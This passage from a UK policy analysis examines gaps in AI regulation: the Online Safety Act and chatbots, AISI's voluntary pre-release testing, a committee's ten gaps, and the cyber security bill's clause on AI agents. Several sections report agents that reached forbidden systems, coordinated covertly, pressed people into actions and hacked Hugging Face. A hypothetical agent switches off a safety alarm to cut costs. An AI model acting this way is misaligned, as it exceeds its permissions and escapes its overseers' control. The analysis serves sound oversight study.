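The second view is clearly stronger on timing, but the gap in the Act's coverage explains less than that view implies. The images that caused the outcry came from the Grok account on X, where the Act already applied. X already had a duty to assess the risks before making significant changes, and Ofcom could already fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Bringing every chatbot under the Act would give users of single-user chatbots the same protection that X's users had in January 2026, which did not stop the images from spreading.

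Even where the law covers a service, it may not keep users safe. At the start of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) session on 3 November, the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child safety duties began, though that is early to judge a law of this size.

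The new power improves on the old position in one way. If developers invent another kind of service that falls outside the Act's categories, ministers can bring it under the Act by regulation, without waiting for a bill. But the power only covers harm involving illegal content or priority offences. To address a case like the 13-year-old's skipped meals, ministers would have to find another power or go back to Parliament.

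## Who deals with dangerous capabilities that belong to no sector?

No British regulator has the job of checking whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. AISI looks for these dangers, but it relies on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that build the models. In November 2026 a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

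### Dangers that come with the model

The same training gives a model both useful and dangerous abilities. A model that has learned enough biology to explain how vaccines work may also be able to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. One that can find and repair flaws in programs can probably find flaws to exploit. An agent that can work alone for hours on a useful task can also spend hours on something nobody asked for. The developer decides how far to restrain the model, for instance by training it to refuse some requests.

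Deployers have some influence over how much damage a model can do, because they decide whether to give it internet access, for example. But the British bank tests its mortgage assistant on mortgage questions. It has no reason to ask about viruses and no staff who could judge the answers, so the FCA would learn nothing about this danger by inspecting the bank. Combining every regulator's findings would not help much either, because an attacker would use whichever version of the model had the weakest safeguards.

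Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 and Chemical Weapons Act 1996 make it a crime to develop such weapons, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hacking. These laws are aimed at the attacker and do not require a developer to find out whether its model would help one. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, gives advice but is not a regulator.

Experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). The evidence is firmest for hacking. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*, written statement to Parliament, 7 September). At that rate, models would go from managing one-hour tasks to managing 16-hour tasks in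 20 months, and the newest models were ahead of the trend.

Real attacks also seem to be increasing. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, though some of the rise could come from victims getting better at recognising AI's role (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner. The head of MI5 has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for this purpose, but their ability to do so is much harder to establish.

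### What AISI does

The government set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Narayan says its purpose is to understand what the most advanced systems can do, help developers make them more secure before release, and give ministers independent evidence.

AISI's most distinctive work is testing models before public release. Typically, a developer gives AISI's scientists early access to a model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The scientists set it tasks, such as finding weaknesses in a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. They may also try to defeat the safeguards the developer plans to use. AISI reports the results to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

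Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They also note that it has drawn leading technical staff into government for less than they could earn elsewhere, and that testers in several other countries use its evaluation software, Inspect. If the government had waited for a statute before hiring anyone, it would have had none of these findings, staff or tools in 2026.

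But AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, disclose an incident or delay a release, even if it thinks the model is too dangerous to release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

### Access, lost and regained

At Bletchley, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. By May 2024, the institute had been unable to test some of them before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused to submit its models and to publish the developer's reasons. The government of the day had said in February 2024 that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, Computer Weekly reported.

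AISI's access to models was clearly better by 2026 than it had been in 2024. In May 2026 the government told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic on its Mythos model (Westminster Brief). "Engaged" is vague about how long AISI had with each model and how much it could see.

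In July Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He was talking about Britain's access in general and did not mention AISI's tests.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026),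 in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, which suggests that AISI's access was already unreliable.

The White House reversed its request 17 days later, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

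British law could have dealt with the 2024 problem more easily than the 2026 one. Parliament could require developers to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain, but it cannot bind the White House. Such a law would still have made some difference in September, because the White House had only made a request and the developers had no British legal duty to weigh against it.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

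In his September statement, Narayan also told Parliament about a series of incidents involving AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported over the summer. In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. Agents got into real computer systems they were not supposed to reach and set up unintended channels for coordinating with one another. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Some agents tried to get people to do things in the real world that the agents' operators had not intended. In its letter to Narayan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

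When AISI detected its own incident, it stopped all relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting its agents' internet access more tightly and monitoring evaluations in real time.

Narayan asked MPs to keep the incidents in proportion. All arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as though they were after they reached the real internet. He said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

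This suggests that known precautions can still contain today's agents, which is reassuring. It gives less reason to trust the people running the tests to take those precautions, since two leading developers and the government's own experts were among those who took too few. Narayan added that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards of their own jurisdictions. A regulator that checked only those organisations would therefore have found little to correct.

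The incidents also pose a particular problem for context-based regulation because they happened before there was any product, deployer or customer, so a sector regulator had no context of use to examine.

### The committee's ten gaps

The business committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. Its first witnesses included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, and AISI and senior officials appeared last (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

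The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November. The committee praised AISI but wants new law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified and applies each to the earlier example of a model that might help an amateur make a poison. The four groups in the table are not the committee's own.

| What is missing | The committee's gap | The question for the poison example |
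|---|---|---|
| Standards | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | How much help is too much? |
| Standards | Controls on training, internal use and containment | Must the developer secure the model while only its own staff can use it? |
| Standards | Evidence of safety before release | What must the developer show first? |
| Information | Statutory access to models | Can a public body insist on testing it? |
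| Information | Independent verification | Who checks the developer's own tests? |
| Information | Mandatory incident reporting | Who has to be told if someone has already used it this way? |
| Power to act | Power to restrict or halt deployment | Can anyone delay the release? |
| Power to act | Safeguards for irreversible release | What if the developer lets anyone download it? |
| Remedies | Liability and redress | Who compensates the victims? |
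| Remedies | Protection for whistleblowers | Can a worried employee safely raise the alarm? |

### Missing standards

AISI can measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task, but it can't determine by measurement how much help society should accept. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament must decide that. At present, developers largely set their own limits. MPs have been asking for public limits since at least May 2024, when the science committee asked ministers to say which indicators, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, would trigger legislation.

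A standard that applied only at release would have missed every one of the summer's incidents. It would also miss a growing share of what frontier developers do. On 29 November, AISI's two directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. A developer might therefore run its most capable system internally for months before offering it to anyone else.

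It is hard to define what should count as evidence of safety before release. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A law that required proof could amount to a ban on the most capable future models, while one that required only the best available evidence could let developers release models whose safety nobody had established. Parliament would have to choose between these standards or set different ones for different dangers.

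### Missing information

A regulator with the right to test a model could not tell from testing alone whether the developer's other safety claims were true. Questioning Burnham on 30 November, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There can be good reasons for redaction, including security, but the public then has to trust the company that the hidden parts do not matter. An inspector with legal powers could read those parts and keep them confidential, as regulators in other fields already do.

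The public learned of the recent agent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody knows how many similar incidents have stayed private. In September the science committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. In October the government promised that its work on the cyber security bill would include examining ways to report serious incidents and near misses.

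A reporting duty can still fail to cover important incidents. GovAI notes that officials in California, which has such a duty, said the Hugging Face incident did not meet their threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. A British duty would need a threshold low enough to include near misses, and someone to investigate them.

### Missing power to act

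In October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The advice is sensible, but he had no general power to enforce it. Suppose AISI found, a week before a launch, that a model's safeguards against helping with poisons were easy to defeat. It could tell the developer and warn ministers. Ministers could criticise the company in public, which might well work, since few companies would want to launch a product under such a warning. But AISI needs the company's goodwill to test its next model, so it has reason to be careful about public criticism.

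Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), run the model on their own computer and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test these models without permission, but only after their release. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

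If a closed model with a dangerous new hacking ability came out in January, an open model with similar ability might therefore follow between May and August. Safeguards on the closed model would still be worthwhile, because they would give hospitals and banks time to fix weaknesses in their systems. But the safeguards would not keep the ability from attackers for long.

This may be the gap that British law can do least to close. The committee observes that Chinese developers are producing a growing number of open-weight models, and that most of the best models, both open-weight and closed, come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Although Parliament could regulate a developer that published a model from the UK, it could not recall a model published in China.

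### Missing remedies

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has already complained that developers pass too much liability to deployers. Victims of an attack, such as a poisoning, would also have to find out which model the attacker had used, show that its help had made a difference, and persuade a court that the developer, and not only the criminal, was responsible. After a very large attack, the damages could exceed what the developer could pay. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to rare catastrophes.

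Whistleblowers matter more when outsiders have no right to information. Without the former employees who spoke on 13 October, the committee would have had to rely much more on the companies' accounts of their own safety work. British employment law mainly protects people who work in Britain, so better whistleblower protection there would help people such as Google DeepMind's London staff but do little for most employees of American developers.

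### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Ministers have not ruled out compulsion. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". So far it has relied on cooperation and public spending, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving agents.

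On 30 November Burnham went further than his ministers had. He read out the conclusion of AISI's letter, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though its directors remained highly uncertain about this. He then set out four principles:

- Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and intervene.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
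- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how well developers manage the risks.
- AI should serve the public good, which includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Binding versions of these would close several of the committee's gaps. Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and they place no duty on any developer.

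The argument for keeping testing voluntary is that it has given Britain access and expertise, which compulsion could put at risk. A willing developer may provide an early version of its model, reduce the safeguards and lend engineers to explain the results. A developer under a legal order might provide only the minimum its lawyers advised, or launch later in Britain. Some of AISI's researchers might also leave if their work turned into inspections and legal notices.

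The record supports the part of the argument about what cooperation has achieved. AISI has tested many leading models and attracted people government usually struggles to hire. Even the committee says voluntary cooperation made AISI's "invaluable work" possible.

There is much less evidence that compulsion would undo this, because Britain has never tried it on frontier models. The nearest British example, the Snap case, suggests the opposite, since the ICO got the company's risk assessments only after a formal demand. But the comparison is only a weak guide, because documents about a chatbot are far easier to demand than useful access to an unreleased model.

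Officials could still rely on cooperation and use a legal power only if a developer refused. A separate body could hold that power, so that AISI's scientists would not become regulators and AISI would not regulate a kind of testing that had gone wrong when AISI did it.

The voluntary system has worked while developers and the US government have wanted it to. AISI regained its access in October because the White House changed its mind, and AISI would otherwise have had no option but to keep asking.

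## How far does the cyber security bill reach AI agents and their makers?

The government's main legal response to the summer's incidents with AI agents is a clause added to a bill that was already in Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill is meant to keep services such as water and electricity running when their computer systems fail or come under attack. Ministers tabled the clause on 19 October 2026, and the Lords agreed to it a week later. The clause could lead to rules for an agent that goes wrong at a water company, and perhaps for the developer of the model behind it, but the bill offers much less if the same agent goes wrong at an online shop.

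### Essential services and their suppliers

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which the UK made under an EU directive. The regulations apply to "operators of essential services" in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, usually above a certain size. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, except small ones. All must take proportionate steps to secure the systems their services depend on, and must report serious incidents.

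Twelve sectoral regulators with widely differing scope and powers enforce the 2018 regime, according to Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*. For example, the Drinking Water Inspectorate regulates water companies in England, and the ICO regulates digital services. The bill keeps this arrangement. A minister told the Lords on 14 July, "We regulate only where we must", and called the scope of the regulations precise (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

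The bill brings into scope data centres, larger managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and "large load controllers", which can remotely adjust the electricity use of many appliances. It covers these companies if they provide the relevant service in the UK, wherever they are established, as Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. The bill also speeds up incident reporting, requiring a first notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

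A "regulated person" is, broadly, anyone with duties under the regime. The bill adds a new kind, the "designated critical supplier". In the bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company that met four conditions:

- It supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential, digital or managed service.
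- The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK.

A small supplier can qualify for designation. In February, Narayan told the MPs examining the bill that size was an imperfect proxy for risk, and that the supplier provisions would let regulators reach smaller providers (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)). Ministers intend to set designated suppliers' detailed duties in later regulations.

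### The clause on AI agents

For most of its passage the bill had no provision aimed at AI. MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reports that senior lawmakers warned it did not deal with the technology effectively. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services. This was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain a bill. Their explanatory statement, published by UK Parliament, shows that they wanted to know whether the list already included generative models and agents.

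The government announced a change of approach on 12 October. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how the regime could protect essential services against AI-enabled attacks and "loss of control", where an agent escapes human oversight. He said they might, for example, find ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and make sure people learn from incidents.

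The clause followed seven days later. Its purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Any duty to report an incident or test a model would have to come from regulations, which ministers could make only after consulting industry and getting Parliament's approval. The clause also leaves ministers to define some of its terms later.

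Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says ministers would have wide freedom under those regulations to send inspectors into AI companies and test their systems. They could also make developers run their own tests, and penalise any that refused. AISI has never been able to insist on any of this. For agents used in essential services, the regulations could fill two of the gaps the business committee listed in November: statutory access to models and independent verification.

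Much will depend on how the regulations define an agent. Suppose the water company has three AI systems. One answers engineers' questions, another recommends pump settings for an engineer to approve, and the third changes the settings itself. Only the third is clearly an agent. But an engineer who approves 200 recommendations a night may not read them all, so the second system could cause the same flood. If the definition also covered the first system, the company might have to file reports about a chatbot that cannot control the pumps.

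The bill already contained 11 other powers to make regulations, according to the UK government's *Futureproofing* (2025). Ministers could use them to extend the bill to a new kind of service, but only if it is essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. They could also update security requirements and decide which incidents are serious enough to report. They could not create criminal offences or regulate anything unconnected with networks and information systems.

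The government set out those limits a year before the AI clause, but they still show how hard it would be to turn this bill into a general law on AI safety. An agent that shuts down a pumping station is clearly a network problem, but a model can explain how to make a biological virus more dangerous without affecting anyone's network.

### Can a model developer be a critical supplier?

Reports disagree about whether the bill covers AI model developers. Smith says that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The Register, a technology news site, reported that making a foundation model does not by itself bring a company into scope.

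The four conditions for designation largely settle whether the bill covers model developers. They concern what a company supplies and to whom, so The Register is right that merely making a model is not enough. But a developer, even a foreign one, could qualify, as Smith says, if it sold an essential service something the service could not easily do without. The regulator would still have to decide whether to designate the developer.

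How the energy company gets the model also matters:

- If it buys access through the developer's API, the developer supplies it directly. The energy regulator could designate the developer if an outage would cause serious disruption.
- If it buys the same model through a cloud company, the cloud company is the direct supplier. But the developer supplies the cloud company, which the ICO regulates, so the ICO might be able to designate the developer.
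- If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may not even know. It is hard to see how the developer is supplying anything directly, or which of its systems could fail and cause disruption. Smith's open-weight example is therefore doubtful.

Even in the first case, the conditions fit some failures less well than others, because they are about incidents affecting the supplier's systems, such as an outage or a break-in at the developer. They fit less well when those systems are working properly but the model gives a bad instruction. Bad instructions are the main worry about agents, so it made sense for the government to add a separate clause rather than rely only on the supplier rules.

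### The same agent at a water company and an online shop

Suppose a British software firm builds an agent on the Californian developer's model, and a large water company uses the agent to schedule its pumps for times when electricity is cheap. One night, after an update to the model, the agent treats a low-pressure alarm as an obstacle to saving money. It switches off the alarm and leaves the pumps idle, and 50,000 homes lose water.

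The water company would have to report this under the bill, even though nobody had attacked it, because the failure affected systems that an essential service relies on. The Drinking Water Inspectorate could inspect the company, ask why an agent could disable an alarm, and fine it if its precautions were inadequate. The software firm might also have duties if it counted as a managed service provider or a regulator had designated it.

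The water company buys from the software firm, not the developer, so the inspectorate probably could not designate the developer as a direct supplier. The ICO might be able to designate it if the software firm is a regulated managed service provider, but the ICO would have to show that the developer's own systems were critical. Otherwise, examining the update would require regulations under the AI clause.

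A week later, an online shop that sells its own furniture uses the same agent to handle stock and refunds. The agent cancels 20,000 orders and emails some customers other people's addresses. The shop has no duty to report under the NIS regime, however large it is. It is not an online marketplace, because it does not host other sellers, and retail is not one of the essential sectors.

| | Water company | Online shop |
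|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | The water company, within 24 hours | Nobody under the bill. The shop must tell the ICO about the leaked addresses unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk. |
| Who can be inspected? | The water company, and the software firm if it is a regulated person | The shop, by the ICO, about personal data |
| Can a regulator question the developer about the update? | Only if the developer is designated or new AI regulations allow it | Only about personal data, unless new AI regulations go further |
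| Can a minister order the agent's disconnection? | Yes, if the threat to the company's systems endangers national security | Not under the bill |

The shop's customers can use consumer law to get their money back, but no regulator is responsible for finding out why the agent cancelled the orders.

It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because people need water more urgently than furniture. But retail failures can be expensive too. Marks & Spencer expected a cyber attack in 2025 to cost it about £300 million. Ministers could use the bill's other powers to add a sector such as food supply if they could show that it was essential, but they seem unlikely to make that case for furniture.

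The stronger objection is that the shop's agent might have failed first. The cancelled orders would then have been a warning, at little harm, that the update made the agent ignore obstacles, and the water company could have switched the agent off in time. But the shop had nobody to report the fault to, so the warning might never have reached the water company. A duty to report near misses would help only if it covered organisations outside the essential sectors or fell on the developer, the one company likely to hear from both customers.

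### Too broad, or too narrow?

Smith's main complaint is that Parliament had too little chance to scrutinise the clause. She pointed out that the government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, and that the Lords debate on 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to examine it in either House. The timetable supports her. MPs had finished examining the bill line by line by 25 February, when Parliament published the amended text, and the Lords received it in June (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). The Lords agreed to the clause just two weeks after Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering changes.

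The government can reply that the real decisions will come later, when it consults on regulations, but that is only a partial answer. As with the chatbot power, Parliament could not normally amend the regulations, so MPs who liked the reporting rules but disliked the inspection powers could not vote for one without the other.

Smith also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for its cyber defences, and that more regulation could delay access to them. She cites research by the think tank GovAI, which found that 7% of models reached the UK later than the US or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. These figures are a reason for caution about new rules. But some releases in Britain were already being held up without an AI statute, and a duty limited to agents in essential services would give developers little reason to withhold a chatbot from users outside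 those services.

Other critics want the bill to do more. A new clause proposed in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers take "last-resort" powers in AI emergencies. It also called for reports on the causes of such emergencies, including AI systems that could escape human oversight. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that peers urged the government in September to adopt similar emergency powers, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems.

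The bill's existing national security powers would partly achieve this, since a minister could probably use them to make the water company disconnect its agent. They would not stop the developer from running the model for everyone else. A switch that shut the model down for everyone would have serious drawbacks, because hospitals and banks might be relying on the model when the minister used the switch.

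The incidents that prompted the clause also show this narrowness, since all of them arose in development or testing. A law built around essential services has an obvious way to deal with such an agent once it disrupts one of those services, but much less power over the laboratory where the problem first arose.

After the Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October, the bill still needed a third reading there, and MPs had to accept the Lords' changes before it could receive royal assent. The consultation and the regulations come after that. When ministers took a similar power over chatbots in April, they needed more than seven months to open that consultation. At that pace, duties specific to AI agents would be unlikely to apply before late 2027.

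## Do the regulators have the staff, money and coordination?

Any new duties on AI agents in essential services would probably fall to the regulators that already enforce the cyber security regime. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, for example, would then need people who could work out why an agent had switched off an alarm. A regulator can have legal powers without the staff or money to use them, and vice versa. The EHRC can act against discrimination in any industry but has little money for it, while AISI has the experts but cannot compel anyone. The difference matters because ministers can usually raise a regulator's budget without a bill in Parliament.

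### Ten million pounds among fourteen regulators

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI expertise and tools. Three months later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the sum "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge". Ministers had asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI. The committee calculated that an equal split would give each of them the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

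That comparison is striking but not very useful, since Microsoft sells much besides AI and a regulator doesn't need to match the income of the companies it regulates. Each share would be about £714,000, enough to employ seven specialists for one year if each costs £100,000 with overheads. The government meant the money as a start, on top of regulators' ordinary budgets, which would be a fair defence if those budgets were keeping up.

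The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this was equivalent to a 35% cut (Computer Weekly). On her figures, the EHRC would now need about £26 million to do what it could do then. The FCA's budget for 2025/26 was roughly £780 million, about 45 times the EHRC's. The FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms, so the gap is not a measure of what either spends on AI. But it helps explain why AWO's lawyers thought a mortgage applicant was better protected than a shift worker, who depends partly on the EHRC.

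There are no comparable public figures for AI staff or AI spending at the main regulators. The CMA's data and technology unit has 80 people, but it does not work only on AI. In 2024 ministers asked the 14 regulators to compare their AI capability with what they thought they needed, but without a common way of counting staff and spending, Parliament can't easily tell which regulators are falling behind.

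How a regulator is funded also affects what it can do about developers. Fees from authorised firms fund the FCA, so a developer outside its perimeter pays nothing towards the work its chatbot creates. Ofcom charges fees too, but the Treasury caps its total spending. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the science committee that the cap had been flat in cash terms for many years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if ministers wanted it to do more on AI. The committee suggested a one-off or recurring levy on industry. A levy seems sensible for companies whose products create work for every regulator, although making it compulsory for developers would probably need its own legislation.

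### The review of powers that ministers promised

The government also promised in February 2024 to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits. The science committee welcomed the promise but pointed out that, with an election coming, Parliament had no time left to fix any gaps the review found. It wanted the next government to finish the review, publish it as soon as it could, and introduce any legislation needed.

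The new government replied in January 2025. It repeated its plan to legislate on the most powerful models and promised to help regulators write guidance for their sectors, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ministers do not appear to have published the gap analysis, and it is unclear whether officials completed it. The committee's current chair, Chi Onwurah, was still asking about it in February 2026.

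Publishing the limits of each regulator's remit would have cost little. Ofcom described its own limits in a letter of November 2024, well before a scandal exposed them. Comparing 14 such descriptions would have shown which risks fell outside every regulator's remit.

### A team to watch for gaps

The 2023 white paper relied on a central government function to identify what individual regulators missed. By February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. The team was to keep a register of AI risks across the economy and flag any that fell between regulators' remits. A steering committee of officials and regulators was due by that spring to exchange knowledge and coordinate.

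Suppose the team had noticed that a model was mixing up people with similar names in six fields. It could have entered the risk in the register, told the six regulators and raised it at the steering committee. If each regulator thought the risk was someone else's job, the team could only have advised ministers, who generally cannot tell an independent regulator which cases to take. Ministers also cannot give a regulator a risk outside its statute until the statute is changed.

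The science committee wanted the steering committee to be able to give regulators "where necessary, direction" when their remits overlapped, while respecting their independence. That could settle which of two regulators should lead, but it would not help with a risk outside both their remits.

It is now unclear which department houses the central function. In July 2026 Burnham abolished the department that had housed it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AI strategy and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office and that there would be an AI Taskforce, but did not mention the team that monitored risk. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that online safety, cyber security and responsibility for the ICO went to the culture department, and AI growth and investment to the business department.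 In September ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department.

Onwurah warned that the departments taking on this work "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026)). A taskforce close to the prime minister may have more influence over other departments than a technology ministry did, but its published purpose is to drive AI strategy and unlock AI's benefits. Watching for risks that no regulator is responsible for is duller work, and easily neglected during a reorganisation.

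### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four of the regulators coordinate through the DRCF, a voluntary body that the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up in 2020 and the FCA joined in 2021. The members share research, look ahead at new technology and publish joint papers, but each keeps its own powers. The EHRC and the MHRA are not members. For 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) planned research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a shared research programme. In June it asked the public what tools regulators, industry and consumers have for keeping the risks tolerable, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026).

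The DRCF's most practical experiment was the AI and Digital Hub, a free advice service that ran for a year from April 2024. A company whose product fell under at least two of the four regulators could send in a question and get one joint answer. *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the Hub received 30 applications, answered nine in full and gave partial help to another 11. The Hub aimed to reply within 56 days, but the accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days.

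One regulator led on each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it through its own procedures. They differed in how much risk they would accept in giving advice, and some were still writing the relevant policy. Applicants also struggled to frame their questions, understandably if they did not know which laws applied. An independent evaluation found that companies gained confidence and saved time and money, and that one made the UK a priority market after getting its advice. The evaluation recommended continuing the Hub on a modestly larger scale. The DRCF instead moved to a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time and began with AI agents.

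The Hub was a reasonable pilot, and the regulators seem to have learned a good deal from it about working together. It also provides the best available measure of how long they take to agree. If four willing regulators needed three to five months to agree on informal, non-binding advice, a binding joint decision about a frontier developer could take much longer. Regulators can move faster when each acts alone. Ofcom and the ICO, which ran separate investigations under separate laws, both contacted X within the first few days of the Grok scandal.

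Evidence is harder for regulators to share than research, because they may need legal permission as well as goodwill. The law that gives the FCA its powers, for example, makes it a crime to pass on firms' confidential information unless a legal exception applies. Computer Weekly reports that Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, told MPs and peers that information-sharing gateways and compulsory audits would stop technology companies from "running one regulator against another".

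### The duty to consider growth

Many regulators, including the ICO, must also "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" under section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015. They must consider the importance of acting only when needed and of acting proportionately. Parliament extended the duty to Ofcom in 2024. The FCA has a separate, secondary objective of helping the UK economy to compete and grow.

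A duty to "have regard" to growth requires a regulator only to consider it. A regulator that does so and still bans a dangerous product has complied, and the duty does not permit companies to break the law. But it influences choices that are at the regulator's discretion, such as whether to open a case. If the ICO has to choose between a year-long investigation of how a developer trained its model and a page of new guidance, growth is a reason to prefer the guidance. Outsiders would find it hard to challenge that choice, because they would probably never learn that the ICO had considered an investigation.

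Political pressure may matter more than the statute. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with a former head of Amazon UK, Doug Gurr, because they wanted the regulator to focus more on growth. Other regulators almost certainly understood that ministers expected the same of them. The government can reasonably argue that regulators get blamed for the harms they allow but rarely for delaying useful products. A duty to consider growth corrects for that, but its effect is strongest where a regulator is already short of staff and looking for cases to drop.

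### Trials that switch off the rules

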